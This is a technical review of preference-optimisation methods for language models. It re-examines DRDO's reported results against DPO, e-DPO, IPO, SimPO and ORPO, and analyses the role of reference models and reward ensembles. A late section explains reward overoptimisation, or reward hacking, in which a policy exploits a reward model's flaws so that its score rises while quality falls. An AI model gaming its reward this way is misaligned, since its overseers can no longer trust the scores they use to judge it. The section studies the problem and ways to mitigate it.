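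An oracle trained on other data adds new observations, and it helps most when the local dataset is small or noisy and the annotators of the other data had similar preferences. Kwon and colleagues compared three teachers for TVKD on HelpSteer2. A teacher trained with DPO on HelpSteer2 gave an MT-Bench score of 3.98, a publicly released instruction-tuned model gave 3.96, and a teacher with only supervised fine-tuning gave 3.73. On HelpSteer2's own test prompts, where a reward model judged the answers and higher is better, the scores were −1.21, −1.56 and −1.46, in the same order. The released model was about as good a teacher as the DPO-trained one for general conversation, but the worst of the three for this dataset. These differences are small and come from a single comparison, but they suggest why local labels remain useful alongside an outside oracle. The labels record what this dataset's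 annotators preferred, which the oracle may never have learned.

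## How strong is the evidence for DRDO?

Nath and colleagues compared DRDO with DPO and with e-DPO, the ensemble version of reward distillation, on summarisation and instruction following. DRDO won or tied every comparison. It probably beats both methods in this setup, but perhaps by less than the headline win rates suggest. The results show no special advantage on ambiguous pairs.

### News summaries

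For summarisation, the researchers fine-tuned Phi-3-Mini on human-written summaries of Reddit posts and then trained it on preference pairs from TL;DR. They used three sets of pairs. The first contains all 44,709 training pairs. The "clear" set contains about 10,000 pairs that are in the upper half for both annotator confidence and edit distance, which measures how much the two summaries differ in wording. The "ambiguous" set contains 10,000 pairs from the lower half on both measures.

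The test used 1,000 news articles from CNN/Daily Mail, so the policies had to summarise a different kind of text from their training data. GPT-4o read each article and a human-written reference summary, then chose the better of two policies' summaries. The researchers swapped the order of the two summaries to cancel out any preference for one position.

| Training pairs | Mean confidence (1–9) | Mean edit distance | DRDO beats DPO | DRDO beats e-DPO |
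|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.0 | 0.12 | 80.8% | 78.3% |
| Clear | 7.3 | 0.15 | 79.1% | 80.9% |
| Ambiguous | 2.7 | 0.09 | 79.8% | 79.0% |

With this many articles, sampling error is only about 2.6 points either way, so the choice of articles cannot explain win rates near 80%. Missing verdicts can't explain them either. Nath and colleagues report that GPT-4o failed to give a verdict on fewer than 10 articles, but 748 wins at a rate of 80.78% imply 926 verdicts, which leaves 74 missing. The other five comparisons have between 57 and 66 missing. If DRDO had lost on every missing article, it would still have won at least 73% of the time.

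The table is much weaker evidence about ambiguity. If ambiguous pairs were DPO's main problem, DRDO's lead should be larger after training on the ambiguous set than after training on the clear one. Its lead over DPO was 0.7 points larger, and its lead over e-DPO was 1.9 points smaller. Both differences are well within the sampling error of about 3.6 points, though a real difference of five or six points would probably have shown up. Nath and colleagues cite the results from the ambiguous set as confirming their hypothesis, but DRDO's lead was about the same after training on either set.

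A larger lead on the ambiguous set would also have been hard to interpret, because the pairs in that set have similar wording as well as low confidence. Fisch and colleagues showed in their bag-of-words model that DPO does the most damage when two responses share most of their words. The experiment never compares a DRDO policy trained on ambiguous pairs with one trained on clear pairs, so it doesn't measure how much ambiguity hurts DRDO itself.

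The researchers also grouped the articles by length and found that DRDO's win rate tended to rise as articles got longer, while the win rates of DPO and e-DPO tended to fall. They take this as evidence that DRDO handles unfamiliar text better. But in a head-to-head comparison the second trend follows from the first, so it adds no further evidence. Length is also a poor measure of unfamiliarity, because a long news article isn't necessarily less like a Reddit post than a short one.

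### Human summaries as a common opponent

GPT-4o also compared each method's summaries with the human-written ones. The human summary won 52.8% of the time against DRDO, 54.4% against e-DPO and 58.5% against DPO. Nath and colleagues write that GPT-4o narrowly prefers the generated summaries, but their table shows the reverse. The table is probably right, because they also write that DRDO did better than the other two methods in this test, which is true only if the percentages are wins for the human summaries.

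These results allow a check on the 81%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a win rate gives a reward difference, so one can place DRDO and DPO on a common scale with the human summaries at zero. DRDO beat the human summaries 47.2% of the time and DPO beat them 41.5% of the time:

$$\log\frac{0.472}{0.528} \approx -0.11, \qquad \log\frac{0.415}{0.585} \approx -0.34, \qquad \sigma(-0.11 + 0.34) = \sigma(0.23) \approx 0.56$$

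DRDO should therefore beat DPO about 56% of the time, or between about 51% and 60% allowing for sampling error. The measured rate was 81%, which would require a reward difference of 1.44, six times as large. Against e-DPO, the predicted rate is 52% and the measured rate was 78%.

The judge's instructions may explain part of the discrepancy. When GPT-4o compared summaries from two policies, it was also given the human summary and told to refer to it. When it compared a policy's summary with the human one, it had no reference. A policy whose summaries resembled the human ones would therefore benefit from the first prompt but not the second. The first prompt also called the news article a forum post, but this should affect both policies equally.

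Alternatively, the Bradley-Terry model may fail here. Suppose that DRDO's summary is one point better than DPO's on every article, and that the human summary is anywhere from 8 points worse than DRDO's to 9 points better, with all values equally likely. The human summary then beats DRDO on 9/17 of the articles, or 53%, and beats DPO on 10/17, or 59%. These rates almost exactly match the measured ones, even though DRDO beats DPO on every article.

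A win rate of 80% can therefore come from a small advantage that appears on most articles. For example, DRDO's advantage could be that it adds fewer stray sentences. One sample e-DPO summary of a concert announcement is accurate but ends with "I'm sorry, but I cannot fulfill this request." If the other methods often did this, they would lose many comparisons with otherwise similar summaries, and a simple filter could remove most of the difference. The researchers chose this example to illustrate a DRDO win, so it doesn't show how common the problem was.

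On either explanation, the practical gain looks modest. Switching from DPO to DRDO raised the win rate against human summaries by about six points. Repeating the direct comparison without the reference summary would be an easy way to find out how much of the 80% depends on the prompt.

To guard against bias in GPT-4o, Nath and colleagues also scored the summaries with their own oracle. DRDO's summaries scored higher than those of the fine-tuned starting model. But DRDO is trained on this oracle's rewards, so the oracle's scores are not an independent check.

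### Instruction following

The UltraFeedback experiments used OPT models with between 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters, and Phi-3-Mini. Each policy first learned from the winning responses through supervised fine-tuning. After preference training, it answered unseen prompts at four sampling temperatures, where a higher temperature makes the output more varied. The oracle then decided which of two responses was better. These are DRDO's win rates in percent, averaged over the four temperatures:

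| Policy | Against fine-tuned start | Against DPO | Against e-DPO | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 125 million | 53 | 62 | 54 | 56 |
| OPT, 350 million | 61 | 68 | 66 | 65 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 82 | 64 | 79 | 75 |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 80 | 64 | 79 | 74 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 72 | 84 | 60 | 72 |

Nath and colleagues report 76% for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, slightly above the average of the entries in their table. The smallest model barely improved on its starting point and lost to it at the lowest temperature, with a 47% win rate. The researchers suspect that length played a part, because the smaller models wrote longer responses.

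The main weakness of these results is that the judge was DRDO's own teacher. The bias may be smaller than it would be for d-DPO, because DRDO's regression affects the generated text only through the shared layers, but nobody has measured it. Sun and colleagues' experiments showed that a high score from a learned reward model is weak evidence of better answers.

The Phi-3-Mini results also raise doubts about the DPO baseline. DRDO beat DPO 84% of the time but beat the fine-tuned start only 72% of the time, which suggests that DPO made the model worse. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these rates imply that DPO would beat the fine-tuned start only about 32% of the time. But in a smaller Phi-3-Mini experiment in the same paper, after 400 training steps, DPO beat the fine-tuned start on 31 of 40 UltraFeedback prompts and DRDO beat it on 33. The rates in this experiment imply that DRDO would beat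 DPO about 58% of the time, compared with 84% in the larger one.

The main runs lasted 1,000 steps, so DPO may have overtrained after step 400. The 40 prompts may also have been unrepresentative. The researchers did tune DPO, trying four values of β and choosing the smallest, 0.1. An even smaller value might have worked better, but in the 40-prompt experiment β = 0.01 won on only 27 prompts. The paper doesn't mention choosing the best checkpoint for each method, which would be the natural way to rule out overtraining.

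As the sampling temperature increased from 0.2 to 0.9, DRDO's win rate against DPO rose from 80% to 88% with Phi-3-Mini but fell from 70% to 59% with the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model. The evidence that DRDO is robust to more varied sampling therefore comes mostly from Phi-3-Mini.

AlpacaEval provides better evidence because its judge, GPT-4 Turbo, was not used in training, although it is closely related to GPT-4, whose scores determined the UltraFeedback labels. DRDO won clearly on the 805 instructions, beating DPO 61.6% of the time and e-DPO 62.0% of the time, with a sampling error of about 3.4 points. Nath and colleagues don't specify which of their UltraFeedback policies they tested.

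The DRDO paper also doesn't report length-controlled AlpacaEval results. These matter more for DRDO than for most methods because its preference term may teach the policy to write longer answers. Without these results or the average length of each method's answers, readers can't tell how much of the 62% comes from length.

### Ablations on forty prompts

To find out which parts of DRDO matter, the researchers removed or replaced one part at a time. They trained Phi-3-Mini with each version on TL;DR for 500 steps. GPT-4o then compared the models' summaries of 40 CNN/Daily Mail articles and scored each summary from 0 to 1.

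| Opponent | DRDO wins | 95% interval | Mean score, DRDO | Mean score, opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRDO without distillation | 85% | 71–93% | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| DRDO without the preference term | 90% | 77–96% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| DRDO with the DPO loss in place of distillation | 80% | 65–90% | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| IPO | 65% | 50–78% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The intervals use Wilson's formula, which is more accurate than the usual one when samples are small. For IPO, the win rate *p* is 0.65, the number of articles *n* is 40, and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

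$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}} \approx 0.637 \pm 0.142$$

The interval runs from 49.5% to 77.9%, which barely includes 50%, so the two methods could be equally good. If they were, a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 would happen about 8% of the time.

DRDO beat IPO on 65% of articles, but their mean scores were equal because IPO won by more. DRDO's average winning margin was 0.09 and IPO's was 0.16, so the gains nearly cancel when weighted by how often each method won: 0.65 × 0.09 − 0.35 × 0.16 ≈ 0.003. This may be the most important comparison in the paper because IPO needs no oracle, but the main experiments leave IPO out.

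The 90% win over DRDO without the preference term is weaker evidence for combining labels with scores than it appears, because the result was predictable. Without that term, training changes only the reward head and the shared layers. The language head keeps its old weights while the internal states it receives shift, and the loss doesn't penalise any damage to the text, so the student's writing could improve only by chance.

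This ablation shows that a policy needs some loss on the words it produces, but not that labels add anything to an oracle's scores. Testing that would require comparing DRDO with d-DPO, which needs no labels, using the same oracle. Nath and colleagues did not make this comparison, since they ran only the ensemble version of d-DPO.

The other two ablations are more informative. The policy trained on the preference term alone lost 85% of the time, and the one trained on that term plus the DPO loss lost 80% of the time. Both intervals are well above 50%, so the regression on the oracle's scores probably helped in these runs.

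The regression may, however, have helped by slowing the preference training rather than by transferring knowledge from the oracle. The researchers used the AdamW optimiser, which scales each update according to the recent size of the gradients, so a loss term on its own gets full-sized updates however small its weight. When the regression is present, its gradients can take up much of each update to the shared layers. Removing it gives the preference term more influence over those updates, and the policy may have overtrained as a result. Training the version without the regression at a lower learning rate would test this. So would keeping the regression but shuffling the oracle's scores between pairs, which would preserve the slowing effect but remove the oracle's information.

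According to Nath and colleagues, distillation contributed slightly more than the preference term, but in their table, removing the preference term hurt results more. The difference is two articles out of 40, and they acknowledge that it isn't significant.

### Replication and a fairer test

Nath and colleagues last revised their DRDO preprint in January 2025, and its public record lists no journal or conference, whereas Fisch and colleagues published the paper introducing e-DPO in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. A limited search found no peer reviews, published version, independent replication or later paper using DRDO as a baseline, though it could have missed some papers that cite the preprint. All the evidence found for DRDO therefore comes from the group that designed it. That group does not report repeating its main runs with different random seeds, so the intervals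 above account for the choice of prompts but not for variation between training runs.

An independent group testing DRDO would first have to determine whether its preference term divides or multiplies, and whether it sums or averages log-probabilities over tokens. Without the original code, the group would have to run all four combinations.

The models also need updating, since the OPT models date from 2022, Phi-3-Mini dates from 2024, and none of the policies is large. A current open-weight model would already have gone through extensive preference training, which could leave less for any of these methods to improve. The training pairs should include responses from that model, because fresh responses mattered more than the choice of loss in some of the earlier experiments.

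The two most important baselines to add are d-DPO with DRDO's own oracle and a weighted sum of DPO and distillation, such as Zhang and colleagues' DP3O. d-DPO would show whether it is better to fit the oracle's scores with the reward head than with the policy's probabilities. The weighted sum uses the same two signals as DRDO, so it would show whether DRDO combines them well. IPO and supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses would also be easy to add. Every method should get the same number of tuning runs, its own best checkpoint and several random seeds.

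To test the claim about ambiguity, researchers would need pairs labelled by many people to know how evenly opinion is split. They could match the clear and ambiguous pairs on length and edit distance, give each method one label per pair, and see whether DRDO's lead grows on the ambiguous set. Detecting a five-point change in a lead near 80% would take about 1,100 test prompts per set.

People should judge at least part of the test, alongside a model that was not used to train the policies or label their training data. The judges should see the same instructions in every comparison, and the results should be adjusted for response length. If DRDO's true win rate over IPO were 65%, about 85 prompts would give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. At a true win rate of 55%, the same chance would require nearly 800 prompts.

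## Can these methods do without a reference model?

A reference model defines which policy counts as optimal, restrains the policy during training, and takes up memory. Developers can avoid nearly all of this memory use while keeping the reference. They can also train good policies without the restraint if they start from a well fine-tuned model and stop early. Removing the reference from the objective is harder to justify, at least for d-DPO, because only the oracle's scores would then keep the policy away from gibberish.

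### Memory

DPO and d-DPO use the reference model only for its log-probabilities of the two responses in each pair. With a fixed dataset these never change, so developers can compute them once before training and get the same loss. They need to store only the difference between the two log-probabilities for each pair. This takes about 250 kilobytes for the 61,135 training pairs of UltraFeedback, whereas a reference model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 gigabytes in the usual 16-bit format.

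In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, Lambert says that dropping the reference model saves 50% of peak memory. The real figure depends on the setup. In full training with the Adam optimiser, a policy commonly needs about 16 bytes per parameter for its weights, gradients and running averages, and a frozen reference adds only 2. If developers train small adapter layers on top of frozen weights, the reference is the same network with the adapters switched off, so they need no second copy.

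Nath and colleagues list the lack of a reference model among DRDO's computational advantages, because DPO and e-DPO keep one in memory. If the reference model's log-probabilities are computed before training, doing without the model saves DRDO only one pass over the data compared with d-DPO. DRDO needs a similar pass to compute its oracle's scores.

Precomputing doesn't work for responses that the policy writes during training. HyPO, the hybrid of DPO and a KL penalty, has to run the reference on every fresh sample. The penalty that Fisch and colleagues add in e-DPO avoids this problem because it measures the divergence in the opposite direction:

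$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log\pi(y\mid x)]$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is the supervised fine-tuning loss on responses from the reference model. Developers can generate these responses in advance, so they could keep this kind of anchor without keeping the reference model loaded.

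### Deleting the reference from d-DPO

Without the reference, the d-DPO loss on a pair is

$$\big(\Delta - \beta\,[\log\pi(y_1\mid x) - \log\pi(y_2\mid x)]\big)^2$$

This is ordinary d-DPO with a reference that gives every response the same probability, since equal log-probabilities cancel. The reference has become uniform. Fisch and colleagues' theorem still holds if the set of possible responses is finite, and the optimal policy is now proportional to *e*^(*r*/β) alone. In the earlier example with three responses:

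| Response | Reward | Reference | With it, β = 1 | Without it, β = 1 | With it, β = 10 | Without it, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.20 | 0.471 | 0.665 | 0.223 | 0.367 |
| B | 1 | 0.50 | 0.433 | 0.245 | 0.504 | 0.332 |
| C | 0 | 0.30 | 0.096 | 0.090 | 0.274 | 0.301 |

At β = 1 the change raises the average reward from 1.38 to 1.58, but it also alters the effect of a large β. A large β used to hold the policy near the fine-tuned model, and now it pulls the policy towards choosing at random, as the columns for β = 10 show. The divergence from a uniform distribution over *N* responses is log *N* minus the policy's entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability, so penalising that divergence is the same as rewarding randomness.

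With three sensible responses this does little harm, but a language model can also write garbled text. Suppose the reference finds a garbled response 100,000 times less likely than a good one, and the oracle mistakenly scores the garbled response 1 point higher. The odds of the garbled response against the good one under the optimal policy are then *e*^(1/β), divided by 100,000 if there is a reference:

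| β | With the reference | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00003 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 22,000 |
| 0.05 | 4,900 | 490 million |

At β = 1, the reference model makes the oracle's mistake harmless. Without the reference model, the policy produces the garbled response almost three times as often as the good one. But below β ≈ 0.087, the oracle's mistake outweighs the reference model's effect.

Even if the oracle made no such mistakes, the number of garbled responses would be a problem. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of the roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens are good, and the oracle gives all the good ones one score and all the garbled ones a lower score. With a uniform reference, garbled text gets most of the optimal policy's probability unless the gap between the scores exceeds 852β. At β = 1, no ordinary reward model produces a gap that large. At β = 0.003, a gap of 2.6 is enough, but overrating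 a single response by 1 point then multiplies its odds by about 10¹⁴⁵. Without a reference, β therefore has to be small to keep gibberish out and large to limit the effect of the oracle's errors.

Training on a fixed dataset won't reach this optimum, since the loss covers only the responses in the data. The bread example shows the effect on those responses. The long answer A has a log-probability of −40 and the short answer B has −12, a gap of −28. With Δ = 1 and β = 0.1, ordinary d-DPO has to raise the gap by 10, to −18. Without the reference, the target is +10, so the gap has to rise by 38. If the oracle scored the two answers equally, ordinary d-DPO would leave the gap alone, while the version without a reference would try to raise it by 28, to zero, even though the gap reflects ordinary differences in length and fluency.

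### What keeps DRDO near its starting point

DRDO has no reference model either, but this algebra doesn't apply to its regression, which fits the reward head's scores and not the policy's probabilities. If the oracle overrates a garbled response by 1 point, the student's reward head learns to overrate it too, but the student won't necessarily write it more often. DRDO's preference term compares plain log-probabilities, which is equivalent to using a uniform reference.

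Nath and colleagues leave the reference model out of DRDO because they think keeping the policy close to it interferes with learning preferences. Leaving it out helps if the labels and scores are accurate for the text the policy goes on to write, but nobody has checked them on text very different from the training data. DRDO therefore depends on other restraints.

The most important factor is probably that the student starts as a fine-tuned policy that already writes fluent text. Training then changes it in small steps. The preference term also raises the probability of the winning responses, which are mostly fluent too. Because the dataset is fixed, the policy never trains on its own output, so training can't reinforce garbled responses that the policy generates and the oracle overrates. Finally, training is short. The main runs lasted 1,000 steps, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ that decayed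 during training.

Nath and colleagues write that distilling on the same preference data ensures that the policy stays within the data distribution. But fixed data only determine which responses training directly makes more or less likely, not where the rest of the probability goes.

In a small experiment, Nath and colleagues measured how far the policy moved from the fine-tuned model it started from. They trained Phi-3-Mini with DRDO and DPO, and every 100 steps they sampled responses to 40 held-out UltraFeedback prompts. The table gives the average KL divergence per token from the starting model. The last column shows how often the policy beat the starting model after 400 steps, as judged by the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT oracle.

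| Method | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRDO, γ = 1 | 0.82 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 1.71 | 75.0% |
| DRDO, γ = 2 | 0.44 | 1.51 | 1.67 | 1.63 | 82.5% |
| DRDO, γ = 5 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 60.0% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 77.5% |
| DPO, β = 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.17 | 1.35 | 67.5% |

The paper describes DRDO's divergence at γ = 2 as slightly larger than DPO's at β = 0.1, but it is almost four times as large (1.63 against 0.44). At 1.63, a typical token in the policy's responses is about five times as probable under the policy as under the starting model. For DPO, the factor is about 1.6. Both figures may be somewhat too high, because the sampling settings favoured tokens that were already likely under the policy.

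DRDO's divergence leveled off after step 200, so there is no sign that it keeps growing without a reference model. But the paper reports divergence for only the first 400 of a full run's 1,000 steps. If the batches held 64 pairs, as in the main runs, those 400 steps cover only about 25,600 pairs, less than half of UltraFeedback.

Nath and colleagues conclude that DRDO offers a better trade-off between reward and divergence, but the table doesn't support this. DRDO at γ = 2 has the highest win rate, and DPO at β = 0.1 has a lower divergence at every step, so neither is better on both measures. DPO at β = 0.1 beats the other two DRDO settings on both measures at step 400. The lead in win rate for DRDO at γ = 2 is also only two prompts out of 40, and the 95% intervals overlap (68% to 91% for DRDO and 62% to 88% for DPO).

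### SimPO, ORPO and CPO

Three well-known methods from 2024 learn from preference labels without a reference or an oracle. Let *z* be the log-probability of a response and |*y*| its number of tokens. Meng and colleagues' Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) compares averages per token and requires the winner to lead by a margin *m*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\,\frac{z_w}{|y_w|} - \beta\,\frac{z_l}{|y_l|} - m\right)$$

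Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), which Xu and colleagues developed for machine translation, compares the full log-probabilities and adds supervised fine-tuning on the winner:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta z_w - \beta z_l\big) - z_w$$

Hong and colleagues' Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) also has a supervised term, but it compares odds. Let *p* = *e*^(*z*/|*y*|), the typical probability of a token in the response. With a weight λ on the comparison, the loss is

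$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p_w - \lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right)$$

(Here *p_w* is a token probability, and not the preference probability that DRDO's focal weight uses.)

Suppose the long answer about bread has 40 tokens with an average log-probability of −1, and the short one has 6 tokens with an average of −2. CPO compares the totals, −40 and −12, so it starts with a gap of 28 against the long answer. SimPO compares the averages, so it starts with a gap of 1 in favour of the long answer. ORPO also uses the averages, and gives the long answer odds 3.7 times those of the short one. Averaging removes most of the effect of length, as DPO does by subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities.

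*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) points out that SimPO can be treated as having a uniform reference. The match is exact if that reference picks each token uniformly at random from the vocabulary, because every response then has the same average log-probability under the reference, and the averages cancel.

The same paper compares SimPO and ORPO with methods that use a reference model, but it doesn't include CPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues gave all the methods the same fine-tuned starting models and preference pairs, and generally tried at least six values of β and several learning rates for each method. They dropped ORPO's supervised term because the models were already fine-tuned, and added a β that scales the log-odds.

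Their comparison also includes Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning (ASFT), another method without a reference model. Before they add β, its preference term simplifies to −log *p_w* − log(1 − *p_l*), the negative log of the product *p_w*(1 − *p_l*). DRDO's preference term probably should contain this product instead of a division, though ASFT has no focal weight and uses token averages. NCA, which learns a separate target for each response, does use a reference model.

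The TL;DR column shows how often GPT-4o preferred summaries written by a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to the dataset's own. Arena-Hard tests an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback. The last two columns give Qwen models' average scores on six mathematics tests.

| Method | Reference | TL;DR | Arena-Hard | Maths, 7B | Maths, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | – | 35.6 | 2.6 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
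| DPO | yes | 91.2 | 19.0 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | yes | 91.4 | 19.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | no | 91.6 | 21.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | no | 90.2 | 20.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| NCA | yes | 91.8 | 15.1 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| ASFT | no | 87.2 | 13.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

SimPO and ORPO scored about two points higher than DPO and IPO on Arena-Hard, where each score has a margin of error of about two points. In mathematics, ORPO matched DPO, and SimPO scored slightly lower. These results give little reason to think that a reference model improves a well-tuned policy.

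Whether the loss compares the two responses mattered more than whether it uses a reference model. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO all compare the preferred response with the rejected one, whereas NCA and ASFT raise the probability of one and lower that of the other separately. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested four methods of each kind. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, all four that compare the responses scored higher on every measure than all four that don't. If the kind of loss made no difference, this result would happen once in 70 times.

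They suggest that the separate losses waste some of the model's capacity on moving both responses' scores up or down together, which doesn't change their order. In a simulation with tiny networks, the gap appeared at intermediate sizes and disappeared once the network was large enough. DRDO's preference term combines both kinds of loss, because its logarithm handles the responses separately and its focal weight compares them.

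Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested the supervised term that ORPO normally includes. These are length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with UltraFeedback used for both stages:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| ORPO with its supervised term, from the base model | 14.8 |
| ORPO with its supervised term, after fine-tuning | 13.4 |
| ORPO without its supervised term, after fine-tuning | 24.1 |
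| DPO, after fine-tuning | 23.4 |

Keeping the supervised term lowered performance by about ten points. Imitating the preferred responses may keep a policy fluent, but it can also limit a policy that already writes fluently. CPO and DRDO both directly raise the likelihood of the preferred response, so the same drop could occur with them. DRDO gives the component that does this a small weight, and nobody has measured that component's effect separately from the rest of the preference term.

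### How much the reference restrains training

The gradient of the DPO loss helps explain why removing the reference did so little harm. In Lambert's derivation, with *u* as the implicit reward gap, it is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-u)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The reference appears only in the weight σ(−*u*). It affects how strongly each pair counts, but not the direction in which that pair pushes the policy. The next table gives the weight at the start of training for the bread pair, whose log-probabilities differ by 28:

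| β | With the reference | Without it, long answer won | Without it, short answer won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.0000000000007 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 0.003 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

At β = 1, removing the reference means the label has no effect on training whenever the short answer won. At β = 0.003, removing it makes almost no difference. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that DPO worked best on UltraFeedback with β between 0.003 and 0.01, so the reference probably had little effect in those runs. On TL;DR the best value was 0.05, where the reference would matter more.

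With such a small β, something else has to restrain the model. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained for one pass over the preference pairs, and their best learning rates were between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 1 × 10⁻⁶. Lambert notes that DPO caught on only after developers found that it needs surprisingly low learning rates. The DRDO experiments used a rate 5 to 17 times as high as Gorbatovski and colleagues' best ones for both DPO and DRDO, though the models were different. A high rate makes the choice of β matter more, and may be one reason β = 0.01 did worse than 0.1 in Nath and colleagues' test.

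In DPO with one label per pair, a larger β only slows the policy's move away from the reference model. Nath and colleagues' figures fit this, since after 400 steps the divergence at β = 0.01 was three times that at β = 0.1 and still rising. Lambert also writes that β explicitly sets the KL distance in DPO, which is true of the RLHF objective but not of DPO with one label per pair.

In losses without a reference model, β controls only how soon the updates shrink as the model favors the preferred response more strongly over the rejected one. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that models trained with ORPO and ASFT diverge from the starting model even at high β, because neither loss penalizes moving away from it. Tuning β still improved AlpacaEval scores over β = 1, by 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT.

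A reference may be more useful when the starting model is weak. Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated the comparison after fine-tuning on as little as 1% of their dialogue data, or 2,079 examples. With 1% to 5% of the data, DPO and IPO did better than the other methods. With 10%, every method reached at least 95% of its full-data score. Their advantage with less data might not come from the reference, because SimPO and ORPO also differ from DPO in averaging over tokens. The researchers also kept the settings that had worked best with all the data, which may have suited some methods better than others.

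### References that move

Developers can also keep a reference model but replace it during training. Fisch and colleagues mention this among the proposed remedies for DPO's problems, citing an earlier paper by Gorbatovski and others. REBEL replaces the reference in every round, and NVIDIA replaced it between the three rounds of RPO for Nemotron-4.

As in the REBEL example, a moving reference restrains each round without limiting the total distance. After *k* exact rounds with the same oracle, the policy is proportional to the starting model's probability times *e*^(*kr*/β). The garbled response from before, which the oracle overrates by 1, shows the effect at β = 1:

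| Rounds | Odds against the good response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00003 |
| 5 | 0.0015 |
| 10 | 0.22 |
| 12 | 1.6 |

With a fixed reference, the odds of the garbled response relative to the good one would stay at 0.00003 however many rounds of training followed. If the reference moves, no round changes those odds by more than a factor of 2.7, but the garbled response still becomes more common than the good one in the twelfth round.

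The same arithmetic explains why moving the reference can help. If the fine-tuned model rarely writes the best answer but the oracle scores it highly, a fixed reference keeps that answer rare, while a moving one lets it become common over several rounds. REBEL's results on UltraFeedback don't settle whether moving the reference helps, since its later rounds gained on one chat test and lost on the other.

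Moving the reference takes little extra memory. With a fixed dataset, developers can run the current policy over the pairs at the start of each round, store the log-probabilities, and continue with a single model loaded. Checking the oracle takes more work. Between rounds, people could label a sample of the policy's new responses and retrain the oracle where its rewards disagree with their labels, which would catch the garbled response while it is still rare.

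## Can these methods do without an ensemble of reward models?

These methods can mostly do without an ensemble on ordinary preference data. Fisch and colleagues found that, on Anthropic's Helpfulness dialogues, a policy distilled from a single reward model did almost as well as a policy distilled from an ensemble. The ensemble helped when the training labels were skewed towards short summaries, because some of its reward models did not share the skew. The ensemble that DRDO beat had much less variety, since its three reward models differed only in the starting values of their reward heads. DRDO's wins are therefore weak evidence that one oracle can replace a varied ensemble.

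### Reward overoptimisation

Suppose a reward model scores answers with bullet points too highly. Early in training, the policy's answers improve and their scores rise. Later, adding bullet points becomes the easiest way to raise the score, and the answers get worse while the score keeps rising. This is called reward overoptimisation, or reward hacking. It happened in Sun and colleagues' online experiment, where the learned reward model's scores kept rising while the true judge's scores fell.

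d-DPO and DRDO are less exposed to this than reinforcement learning, because they train on a fixed set of responses. But errors on those responses still enter the training targets. If the teacher scores every long answer 1 point too high, d-DPO at β = 1 makes long answers 2.7 times as likely, relative to short ones, as they should be.

An ensemble is meant to expose such errors through disagreement. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. This example uses five reward models and half the variance:

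| | Good answer | Bad answer that fools one model | Bad answer that fools all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.1, 0.9 | 6.0, 0.0, 0.2, −0.2, 0.0 | 3.0, 3.2, 2.8, 3.1, 2.9 |
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.20 | 3.00 |
| Lowest | 0.80 | −0.20 | 2.80 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.99 | −1.69 | 2.99 |

The mean ranks the second answer above the good one because of a single outlier. The other two rules correct this, but no rule helps with the third answer, because all the models make the same mistake on it.

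The scores also need a common zero point. A Bradley-Terry reward model can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt, so the lowest of five scores may just come from the model with the lowest constant. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) solves this with a small penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores in each training pair close to zero. Reward distillation avoids the problem because it uses only reward differences.

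### The worst case over a set of reward models

Fisch and colleagues bring the idea to offline training. Instead of trusting one reward model, they define a set *S* of plausible ones and look for the policy that does best under the least favourable member:

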